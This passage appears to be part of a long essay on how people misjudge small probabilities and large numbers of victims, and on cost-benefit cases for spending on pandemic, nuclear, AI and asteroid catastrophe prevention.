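| Outcome | Median price at a 1% chance | Median price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $500 off tuition fees | $5 | $478 |
| Winning $500 towards a European holiday | $20 | $450 |
| Avoiding a $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Avoiding a painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

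The students' prices for the tuition discount changed closely with the odds, but their prices for avoiding the shock hardly changed. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of it should be worth about 10 cents, but the median student offered 70 times that. To avoid a 1% chance of the penalty, the median student offered five times the expected loss of 20 cents. The students only imagined the shock, and each saw just one probability, so no student had to justify giving nearly the same price for 1% and 99%.

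The kiss result hasn't held up. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with about 7,000 people, and FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as a failure. The odds of choosing the kiss when the prize was unlikely were more than four times as high in the original experiment, but about 13% lower in the replication. Unusual students probably don't explain the failure, because findings that failed in this project did so in almost every sample, according to the Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated more 60 laboratories each*.

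Klein and colleagues didn't repeat the shock experiment, but a later study with real outcomes found a similar result. In *Money does not stink*, participants gambled either with unpleasant smells or with losing the amount of money they would pay to avoid them. They responded less to probability when gambling with smells than with money.

The reason may be difficulty with the arithmetic rather than emotion. In *Valuing Money and Things* (2010), Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued that people can easily work out 1% of $20, but have no number to multiply when the outcome is an electric shock. A bad smell is both more disgusting than a sum of money and harder to multiply, so the smell experiment can't separate the two explanations. Injury and death are also hard to multiply, so people might respond poorly to the odds of a car crash even if they felt calm about it.

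### Probability neglect

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is while hardly responding to how likely it is. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that this happens especially when people feel strong emotions. He claims only that they respond to probability much less than standard theory predicts, not that they ignore it completely.

In one study he uses as evidence, people waiting for an electric shock had stronger physical reactions when they expected a stronger shock, but not when they thought a shock was more likely. In another, people considered probability when pricing risky investments, but it had little effect on how worried they said they were. A person can therefore understand the odds, act on them, and still feel almost as anxious as someone facing a much bigger risk.

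Other researchers compared reactions to nuclear waste, which tends to provoke outrage, with reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that mostly doesn't. At the same level of risk, people saw nuclear waste as a greater threat and were more inclined to act. The difference was about as large as the effect of multiplying the risk by 4,000. Comparing the danger with normal levels of risk reduced the effect of outrage, but it was still nearly as large as the effect of a 2,000-fold increase in risk.

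Sunstein also ran an experiment, asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was cancer, while others read that the cancer was gruesome, intensely painful and would eat away at their internal organs. With the plain description, the average offer was $71 to remove a one-in-a-million risk and $194 to remove a risk ten times as large. With the gruesome description, the offers were $133 and $241.

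The larger risk raised the average offer by 173% in the plain version and 81% in the gruesome one, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference between those increases wasn't statistically significant. The difference is also much smaller in dollars. The larger risk added $123 to the plain offer and $108 to the gruesome one, so the vivid description mainly raised what students offered to remove even the smaller risk. Neither group came close to offering ten times as much for ten times the risk, which is the clearer result. If the cancer is fatal, students who read the plain version would pay $71 to remove one micromort, but only $19 per micromort to remove ten.

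People often neglect probability even when they have little reason to be afraid. Sunstein describes a study in which people offered the same amount on average for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. In another, people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. All of these numbers may just seem "small". Many people also never ask about probability. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes a study in which only 22% of people looked for information about it when judging risky business decisions.

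These are mostly survey answers, and Sunstein accepts that markets may reflect differences in risk better. Car prices, for example, reflect differences in the risk of serious harm. Buyers who know and care about safety can affect the price even if most buyers couldn't say how much safer one car is than another.

### Flight insurance and the word "terrorism"

Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, asked people what they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight. The average offer was $14.12 for cover against death from terrorism, but only $12.03 for death from any cause. The offers are inconsistent, because a policy that covers every cause of death must be worth at least as much as one that covers only terrorism. Even on its own, $14.12 would be a fair price only if terrorists killed about one air passenger in 7,000.

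Sunstein explains this by suggesting that the word "terrorism" makes people picture a disaster, which crowds out thoughts about probability. But the word might instead make death seem more likely, because people can easily remember attacks, whereas "any cause" doesn't bring anything particular to mind. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Johnson and colleagues also found that people would pay more for hospital insurance covering "any disease or accident" than for insurance covering any reason. That fits the availability explanation rather well, since "disease or accident" suggests examples but is hardly frightening.

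The insurance offers were hypothetical, but fear of terrorism also seems to change what people do. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) that the switch caused about 1,500 extra road deaths over the following year. Nobody knew whether more attacks were coming, so some travellers may have reasonably concluded that flying had become more dangerous, but it would have had to become far more dangerous before a long drive was safer.

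### When the number of victims grows

Scope insensitivity means that people's concern does not grow in proportion to the amount at stake. In the best-known example, a survey published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues told shoppers that migrating birds were dying in ponds of waste oil and asked what they would pay to have nets put over the ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

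Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade later suggested that people who read such a question picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that their answer expresses how they feel about that bird. The number of birds then makes little difference because it doesn't change the picture.

Slovic has found similar patterns with human lives, and calls them psychic numbing, a term from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's work on Hiroshima. In one experiment, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 if it killed 290,000. The grant cost the same in both cases, but people wanted it to save 11 times as many lives when the disease was more common. They seem to have judged the grant by the share of victims it would save, and 9,000 is a much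 larger share of 15,000 than of 290,000.

Concern may sometimes even fall as numbers rise, but the evidence is mixed. Deborah Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported in 2007 that people who had earned $5 for a survey gave an average of $2.38 to charity after reading about Rokia, a hungry girl in Mali, but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. A replication published in 2023, with about 1,000 people, found no such difference.

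*Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) explains scope insensitivity by distinguishing valuation by calculation from valuation by feeling. People who calculate care about quantity throughout the range, while people who go by feeling mostly care whether there is anything to feel strongly about. In one experiment, people would donate more to save four pandas than to save one when dots represented the animals, but about the same when they saw photographs. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* records a mixed result for a replication of another of the paper's experiments, which compared music books with cash. The replication found the predicted pattern, but the pattern accounted for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

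### Bad values or bad surveys

Researchers disagree about whether people who offer $80 for any number of birds lack a sensible value for birds or have one that the survey failed to measure. A lot of money depended on the answer after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Economists used surveys to estimate what the public would pay to prevent another such spill, and Exxon paid for research, including the bird survey, that questioned the method.

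Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, two critics of these surveys, concluded that people weren't reporting a value for the birds. They might instead be expressing general support for the environment or paying for the pleasure of helping. That pleasure needn't be 100 times as great when they help 100 times as many birds.

The economist Richard Carson, who defended the method, blamed the way Desvousges and colleagues had used it. They stopped people in shopping malls and told them that 2,000 birds was "much less than 1%" of the population, 20,000 was "less than 1%" and 200,000 was "about 2%". Someone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen little difference. Carson also listed more than 30 surveys in which people did offer more money for a larger benefit.

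But a survey can pass that test if people will pay more for the larger amount by any statistically significant margin. With enough respondents, it would pass if people offered $80 to save some birds and $100 to save 100 times as many. Such a small increase might be reasonable for birds, if people mainly want the species to survive. It's much harder to defend for human lives, unless the additional people saved matter less than the first ones.

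Better presentation can close some of the gap. Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham (2001) asked people what they would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and showed some of them the risk as marked dots in a large array. People's offers were roughly proportional to the size of the reduction when they saw the dots, but hardly varied with it when they had no visual aid. The dots showed how likely death was rather than what it would look like. For these risks, at least, people seem to have cared about the size of the reduction once they could see it.

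### Extinction and a disaster with survivors

Hardly anyone can picture eight billion deaths as something larger than one billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes by more than the number of deaths: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the gap between peace and the 99% war was larger. Parfit thought the gap between 99% and 100% was much larger, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and humanity might then last for a very long time.

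Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction by asking people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% to make recovery more believable. People who ranked the outcomes in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The table gives the share who chose the difference between 80% and 100%.

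| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

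Parfit was right that most people see a bigger difference between nobody dying and 80% of people dying than between 80% and everyone dying. This isn't an example of scope insensitivity, because it is consistent with counting only the deaths in the catastrophe. In a world of eight billion people, killing 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing everyone else adds 1.6 billion. The majority may have counted correctly and left out the people who would have lived later.

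Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate victims because they feel strongly for them. They used the zebra and sterility versions to weaken that feeling, and more people then chose the step from 80% to 100%, though the increase for sterility among Americans fell just short of statistical significance. The reminder about the long-term future roughly doubled the share who chose that step in both countries.

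The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The happy-future version goes beyond a reminder by giving people new facts about how much extinction would destroy. A person can also think carefully about the future and still deny that it is a loss if happy people never exist. When Schubert and colleagues asked a separate American sample whether an extra happy person makes the world better, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

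In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Reducing the risk of car crashes came last. A car crash is much easier to picture than the end of humanity, so people's priorities can't depend only on how easily they can picture an outcome.

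People ranked extinction sixth even though they didn't think it was almost impossible. The median American estimate was a 5% chance within the next 100 years, and the median Chinese estimate for this century was 15%. But when Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority, the median answers were 30% and 40%.

The researchers then tried to make the size of the loss clearer by having some people first consider how high the risk of everyone dying in a city of a million would have to be to deserve top priority. This lowered the median risk of human extinction that people thought would deserve top priority from 20% to 9.5%. It didn't significantly change how they divided resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education.

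Teaching people to calculate expected value didn't lead them to give extinction risk a higher priority either. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning the calculation, with examples such as preparing for an unlikely volcanic eruption. Most could do the practice problems, but their average priority for extinction risk was −0.69 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with −0.68 for people who had no training.

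The participants' priorities may still have been consistent with expected value, because Coleman and colleagues asked how large the risk would have to be, not how much of it society could remove. Most participants agreed that society could "meaningfully" reduce the risk, but none had to estimate by how much.

### Too little imagination or too much

People who want to extend everyday caution to extinction can take these findings as evidence that we neglect it because we can't imagine it. Someone at the kerb can picture the car without calculating the risk, but nobody can picture eight billion deaths or the loss of all future generations, so concern about them has to come from arithmetic. Corso's dots and the reminder in Schubert's study support this view, since in both cases people gave more weight to quantities they had otherwise neglected. The failed training in expected value counts against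 it, though a quarter of an hour isn't long to change someone's priorities.

The history of seat belts also fits this view poorly. Any driver in 1980 could picture a crash, but about nine in ten left the belt off. People who can picture a crash won't necessarily do so at the right moment, and a safe drive gives them little reason to. Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, suggests using vivid images deliberately, because people who focus on a worst case are more likely to protect themselves against it.

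Sceptics can draw the opposite lesson from the same psychology. If vividness makes small risks feel larger than they are, people's comfort with everyday precautions may come from fear and so be no guide to what they should do about remote disasters. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that people facing a fearsome risk often exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures. The shock prices, the flight insurance and the extra driving in 2001 all fit this account. Stories about the end of the world can be vivid too, so fear might also make the case for preventing extinction seem stronger than it is.

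But a precaution can be worth taking even if people exaggerate the danger, as with fire insurance. On Lewis's figures, looking both ways is worth about 340 times the time it takes. If people felt the danger 70 times too strongly, as the median student seems to have done with the 1% chance of a shock, and the benefit were overstated by the same factor, looking would still be worth almost five times the time it takes. Fastening a seat belt for a one-mile drive doesn't have such a large margin, so a strong feeling that it is obviously worthwhile is much weaker evidence that it is.

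Both kinds of error can affect the same judgement. Suppose someone is considering a 1% chance of a disaster 100 times as large as a familiar one. If they reacted to the probability as the students did to the chance of a shock, and to the size as the shoppers did to the number of birds, they would give the probability about 70 times the weight it should have and the size about a ninetieth. The errors would nearly cancel, leaving them about as worried as the expected value implies, but only because two unrelated experiments happened to produce similar numbers.

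## From one person's risk to everyone's

### Adding up what people would pay

Suppose that each of $N$ people would pay $x$ to lower their own risk of death by one in a million. Now suppose their government could lower by one in a million the risk that a single disaster kills all of them. That also lowers each person's risk by one in a million, so each should again be willing to pay $x$, for a total of $N \times x$.

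The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life implies that avoiding one micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, is worth $14.20. A one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of a disaster that would kill all 330 million Americans is therefore worth about $4.7 billion. At the British value of about £1.90 per micromort, the same reduction for 70 million people is worth about £133 million.

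This scaling argument is based only on each person's own chance of dying. It doesn't depend on future generations or on the end of a nation being worse than the deaths it involves. Anyone who accepts the price of a micromort on the road therefore seems committed to the total, unless the kind of death matters, as it may to parents. A disaster that kills everyone would kill their children too, and most parents would surely pay more to avoid that than to avoid a car crash that killed only them.

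The argument, like the price of a micromort, applies only to small reductions in risk. A cut of one percentage point is 10,000 micromorts, which at $14.20 each would cost every American $142,000, more than many could raise.

A seat belt protects the person who wears it, but protection from a shared disaster goes to everybody, including people who pay nothing. If only one American contributed $14.20 to the $4.7 billion project, that person would get about four millionths of a cent's worth of personal safety. So the calculation can show that a government should tax people for the project, but not that a selfish person should donate to it.

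### What $400 billion might achieve

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this reasoning to government budgets. They argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their risk estimates for the next century from Toby Ord: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk of catastrophe. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. If a catastrophe kills five billion people out of nine billion, each person has a five-in-nine chance of dying in it, so an American's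 risk of dying this way is about 1% over the next decade. Shulman and Thornley put this at about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Their recommendations include prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make that figure plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge collection of worlds that match everything we know about our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

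On these assumptions, the programme saves an expected 181,500 American lives. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, which gives a total of $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and the whole benefit comes ten years later, and discount that benefit by 7% a year. This leaves $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost. Around 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, also exceeds the cost.

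These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. With that figure, the department's main 2021 value of $11.8 million per life, and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. The department has since raised its main value to $14.2 million. Using that value and keeping the other cautious assumptions would roughly double the cautious estimate of the benefit, to $1.3 trillion.

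The programme would cost each of 330 million Americans about $1,200 over the decade and spare each of them 550 micromorts, at $2.20 per micromort. Wearing a seat belt on a drive of four and a half miles costs about the same per micromort, counting only deaths, if the two seconds it takes to buckle are worth a cent.

### Where the case could fail

The assumed cut of 0.1 points matters most, and Shulman and Thornley illustrate it without defending it in detail. In their cautious version, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about one in 1,600, which is some 3% of the risk they start with and sounds easy to achieve. But if the true risk were ten times smaller, the programme would have to remove about a third of it to break even, which sounds hard to do for the same money.

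Some of the starting figures are probably too high for this purpose. Ord's 10% is the risk that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential, which it could do while leaving billions of people alive but powerless. A full-scale nuclear war might also kill fewer than five billion people, and Shulman himself thinks a severe nuclear winter is less likely than some researchers do. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out every disaster that kills fewer than five billion.

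Preventing those smaller disasters may be enough to justify most of the programme. About $300 billion of the spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise is for pandemics, or $30 billion a year. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Such pandemics have happened about once a century, so this means removing a fifth of the risk. If preventing ordinary pandemics justifies that part of the programme, the nuclear and AI measures, which cost up to $20 billion, only need to cut the risk of global catastrophe by about one in 32,000 to be worth the money.

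Shulman and Thornley also suggest that governments should place a higher value on preventing deaths in a catastrophe than on preventing road deaths, because some agencies recommend a higher value for preventing unpleasant deaths from cancer. This step is less secure. Sunstein's law students offered more money to remove a cancer risk when they read a gruesome description of it. The extra money may partly reflect how much worse the death would be, but it may also partly be a reaction to the description. The case works without the higher value, so leaving that value out would be safer.

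Another weakness is that a measure might do nothing or make matters worse. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of their nuclear proposals. If a treaty or a new kind of research has a fair chance of increasing the danger, that possible increase has to be subtracted from the expected reduction in risk. Even if the $400 billion programme passes the test, a government could have better uses for the money, although at about $2.2 million per American life saved, the programme would be cheaper than many safety regulations.

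Shulman and Thornley prefer this case to longtermism partly because it limits spending to roughly what people would pay for their own safety. By contrast, if failing to bring future generations into existence would be an overwhelming loss, a government could justify almost any burden on living people for a minuscule cut in existential risk. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy could keep such a policy.

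This limit excludes some projects that longtermists value highly. A refuge that shelters a few thousand people would barely change an average citizen's chance of survival, although those few thousand might rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as much as citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

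### Separate deaths and shared disasters

A precaution that removes one micromort from each of 330 million people prevents 330 deaths on average, but the number it actually prevents depends on how the risks are connected. If they are independent, as road deaths roughly are, it will nearly always save between about 290 and 370 lives. If they come from one disaster that would kill everybody, it saves nobody in 999,999 cases out of a million and all 330 million people in the remaining case.

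Standard cost-benefit analysis treats these two precautions as equally good, because each person gets the same reduction in risk from either. So does expected utility theory, if every life counts equally. Greaves and MacAskill can therefore compare a cyclist's helmet with a society's defences, even though the helmet protects against a risk each cyclist faces separately and the defences protect against one that everyone shares. People with other views have to consider whether a risk is separate or shared before making such a comparison.

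Someone with Buchak's kind of caution would pay more to prevent the shared disaster. Under the risk function used earlier, $r(p) = p^2$, a gamble is worth the expected result of the worse of two independent tries. With separate risks, the worse of two tries is about 340 deaths, close to the average. With the shared risk, the chance that at least one of the two tries is the disaster is almost two in a million, so the risk counts as 660 deaths, and this person would pay nearly twice as much to remove it. Greaves and MacAskill likewise argue that aversion to risk generally strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes.

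But a person can also be cautious about how much difference they personally make. A donor who badly wants to have saved somebody will prefer 330 near-certain rescues to a million-to-one chance of rescuing everyone. Greaves and MacAskill, discussing people who dislike unknown odds, say it makes more sense for an altruist to worry about how the world turns out than about their own effect on it. That seems right, since the people at risk have no reason to care who saved them. Many donors do care about their own part, though, and a charity that can count the lives it saves will probably raise money more easily.

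Some philosophers deny that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. Suppose the money for either precaution could instead rescue a trapped miner. If we compare people's prospects, the miner faces almost certain death and everyone else faces one extra micromort, so rescuing the miner takes priority over both precautions. If we compare the people who will actually die, the separate risks would kill about 330 people, whose claims are as strong as the miner's even though nobody yet knows who they are. The shared risk would almost certainly kill nobody. A philosopher who reasons the second way could pay for road safety but not for protection against the disaster.

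Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing to add up tiny benefits would rule out too many duties. A Briton who joined the army in the Second World War gave any one other person only a tiny benefit, and the same is true of someone who votes or reduces their carbon emissions. They argue that people have a duty to act in at least some of these cases, and that the most natural explanation is how much is at stake overall. They concede that their examples differ from leaving the miner to die, because nobody in them has to abandon an identified person.

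When the shared disaster would kill everyone on Earth, the scaling argument also leaves out the loss of all later generations, which Parfit thought was the worst part of extinction. A longtermist will therefore think the argument's total is too low.

### The catastrophe, the project and the donor

A claim about preventing a catastrophe can refer to how likely the catastrophe is, how much of that probability a whole project would remove, or how much one contributor would remove. These numbers can differ by many orders of magnitude. The table's last column assumes that a $10,000 gift produces its proportional share of the project's effect.

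| Project | Chance of the catastrophe | Removed by the whole project | Removed by $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's programme, $400 billion | 1.85% per decade | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 40 billion |
| AI safety and policy, $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 this century | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Stronger healthcare systems, $250 billion | 1 in 22,000 this century | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 55 trillion |
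| Finding the remaining large asteroids, $1.2 billion | 1 in 15 billion this century | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 36 quadrillion |

The programme in the first row aims to prevent events that kill five billion people. The others aim to prevent extinction or something equally bad, and their figures come from Greaves and MacAskill. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill take a 0.1% chance of catastrophe as a highly conservative estimate and suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Multiplying the two percentages gives their figure of one in 100,000.

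That is ten times the one-in-a-million road risk that Greaves and MacAskill compare it with. They are much less confident about individuals than about society. In their 2021 paper, they calculate that a $10,000 gift would cut the risk by one in ten billion. (They say here that the whole project costs $10 billion, but the result fits the $1 billion they use elsewhere.) They concede that people are unlikely to find everyday decisions that seem reasonable and rely on such a small probability.

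The closest example they offer is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, which has about a one-in-a-billion chance of making the difference. The donor's chance is a tenth of that, the same as from wearing a belt for about 160 metres. Hardly anyone has a settled opinion about whether that is worth doing, so the comparison can help justify a government's action but does little to justify a donor's.

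A small gift may also not achieve its proportional share. Greaves and MacAskill think that returns probably diminish, because sensible organisations fund their best projects first. In that case, early donors achieve more than their proportional share and late donors achieve less. But a project might need the full $1 billion to work at all. Then only the gift that completed the total would make a difference, and a donor who doesn't know how much others will give would have a small chance of making that gift.

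How much risk a project removes also depends on which other projects are already in place. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point. Adding up their separate effects therefore overstates their combined effect.

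For the same reason, a strong case for spending the next billion dollars doesn't imply an equally strong case for spending the hundredth billion. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, not a more far-reaching one. Someone could accept that society spends too little on preventing catastrophes today without agreeing that the far future should govern most decisions.

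### One vote among millions

Voting lies between wearing a seat belt and donating to prevent a catastrophe. A single vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but the result affects millions of people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit used an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested state had about a one-in-100-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, which would affect about 200 million Americans. By expected value, voting is worthwhile if electing the better candidate benefits the average American more than half as much as voting burdens the voter.

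Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan developed this argument in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). Suppose a candidate's share of the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45% and 55%. With a million voters, that range contains about 100,000 possible totals, so the chance of a tie is about one in 100,000. With 100 million voters, the chance is about one in 10 million. The probability of deciding an election falls as the electorate grows, but the number of people affected rises at about the same rate, so the expected benefit of a vote to society stays roughly the same.

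Gelman, Nate Silver and Edlin later estimated that the average voter had a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If voting takes an hour of time worth $18, and the result affects 300 million people, the better candidate would have to benefit each of them by an average of at least $3.60 for the vote to be worth casting. A selfish voter would need to gain more than $1 billion. So expected value can justify voting in a very large election, but only for someone who cares about other people.

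Like the voter, the donor is unlikely to make any difference, but a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving eight billion people saves 0.8 lives on average. Someone who rejects the donation only because its probability is below one in a million should also reject this reason for voting, since one in 60 million is also below that threshold.

However, people may also vote out of duty, to express support or because their friends do. Millions of Americans vote in states where one party is almost sure to win the presidential race, and the chance of deciding that race can't be why most of them vote. The example shows that a tiny probability can be worth acting on if enough people benefit, but it is much weaker evidence that people already think this way.

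### Aircraft and asteroids

Airliners can fly with one engine out, and pilots repeatedly practise for engine failures that most of them will never experience in flight. On any one flight, the practice almost certainly makes no difference. Suppose it lowers the chance of a fatal crash by one in 100 million on a flight carrying 150 people. At $14.2 million per life, the practice is worth about $21 per flight, or 14 cents per passenger.

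That probability is 100 times smaller than one in a million, but few people think that training pilots is foolish. Over 30 million flights, the training would have about a 30% chance of preventing a crash, and over 300 million flights it would prevent about three. An airline regulator who pays for training therefore saves a fairly predictable number of lives, as a transport department does when it promotes seat belts. Aviation shows that it is unwise to judge a precaution one flight at a time, but not that people would act on such a small probability if the disaster could happen only once.

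Asteroid tracking is a closer match, because a large enough impact could kill everyone. NASA began the Spaceguard Survey in 1996, and by 2012 it had tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, at a cost of $71 million. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the survey lowered the risk of extinction by about one in 2.8 billion. If we value all eight billion people alive today at the American rate, that reduction was worth about $40 million. This estimate is generous, because people in poorer countries would pay less for the same reduction in risk.

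That is a little over half the cost, but it counts only extinction. Greaves and MacAskill assume that one in 100 impacts by an asteroid at least ten kilometres across would end humanity. The other 99 would presumably kill enormous numbers of people, and preventing even a few of those deaths would make up the difference. So the survey can probably be justified without considering future generations.

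The same reasoning gives a very different answer for the asteroids that remain. Finding nearly all of those more than ten kilometres across would cost up to another $1.2 billion and lower the risk of extinction by about one in 300 billion. That reduction is worth about $380,000 to people alive today. Even if counting the other impacts made the benefit 100 times larger, it would be only 3% of the cost. Yet the extra search would help prevent the same kind of disaster, so its supporters could just as easily compare it to a seat belt.

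The extra search for asteroids can be worth funding if we count future people. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of $10^{24}$ people still to come, each $100 spent on the search saves 300,000 lives on average. On their most restricted estimate of $10^{14}$, it saves 0.00003 lives, while $100 spent on mosquito nets saves 0.025. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) answer the title question of *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* with "not in standard population models". The scaling argument avoids this dispute because it counts only living people, but it can't justify the extra search.

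### Small sacrifices and large ones

Fastening a seat belt takes two seconds, voting takes an hour, and the asteroid survey cost about 20 cents per American. None of these examples shows that people would, or should, give up a great deal for a tiny chance of preventing a disaster. This is the best objection to the comparison with everyday precautions, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism* raises it with the example of a free lottery ticket. A person could follow the rule "take precautions against unlikely disasters when they require almost no time or money" and do everything a careful driver does.

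Defenders of expected value can reply that their theory also predicts only small sacrifices in everyday life. An ordinary precaution protects one person, or at most the people in one car, so its expected benefit is too small to justify a large sacrifice. Both rules therefore have nearly the same implications for seat belts, and we can't judge which is better from the fact that people wear them. This weakens the original argument just as much as the objection.

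We can compare precautions by their cost per expected life saved. Wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive costs one cent and has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a life. The $10,000 gift costs a million times as much and is a tenth as likely to succeed, so its cost per expected life saved is the same if success would save ten million people.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds | Cost per expected life |
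|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt, one mile | 1 cent | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | $10 million |
| Seat belt, ten miles | 1 cent | 1 in 100 million | 1 | $1 million |
| Shulman and Thornley's programme, Americans only | $400 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 181.5 million | $2.2 million |
| Gift to AI safety on Greaves and MacAskill's figures | $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 8 billion | $12,500 |

If the AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the gift is 800 times as cost-effective as the seat belt on a one-mile drive. But Greaves and MacAskill also say that mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000. If we count only people alive today, that makes the nets about three times as cost-effective as the gift. Greaves and MacAskill intend their AI figures as lower bounds, so the true comparison might favour AI safety. Still, a donor who is persuaded by the seat-belt argument and doesn't count future people could reasonably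 buy mosquito nets instead.

A large sacrifice can also hurt more than its dollar amount suggests, because people give up their least important spending first. With logarithmic utility, giving away $10,000 of a $50,000 income hurts about 1.12 times as much as it would if every dollar mattered equally. For $45,000, the ratio is about 2.5. These adjustments belong on the cost side of the calculation, but they are small compared with a factor of 800.

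The real objection may be that morality can't demand such large sacrifices, whatever the odds. Greaves and MacAskill accept that there may be an absolute limit, but say that rich societies are nowhere near it. Their example of the wartime volunteer is more relevant here than the seat belt, because the volunteer risked their life and almost certainly didn't change the outcome of the war. Many people admire that choice, though perhaps for other reasons, such as loyalty or taking a fair share of the danger. A soldier can also do some definite good without deciding the war.

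To tell whether someone objects to the sacrifice or to the low probability, we can ask whether they would pay $12,500 to save one person for certain. If they wouldn't, they object to the size of the sacrifice. If they would, but still refuse to make the gift even though they believe the figures, they object to the long odds.

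## Measured probabilities and guessed ones

Britain's figure of 2.7 car occupants killed per billion vehicle miles comes from counting deaths and estimating traffic, and officials can check it against other years. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate the risk of extinction by counting past cases.

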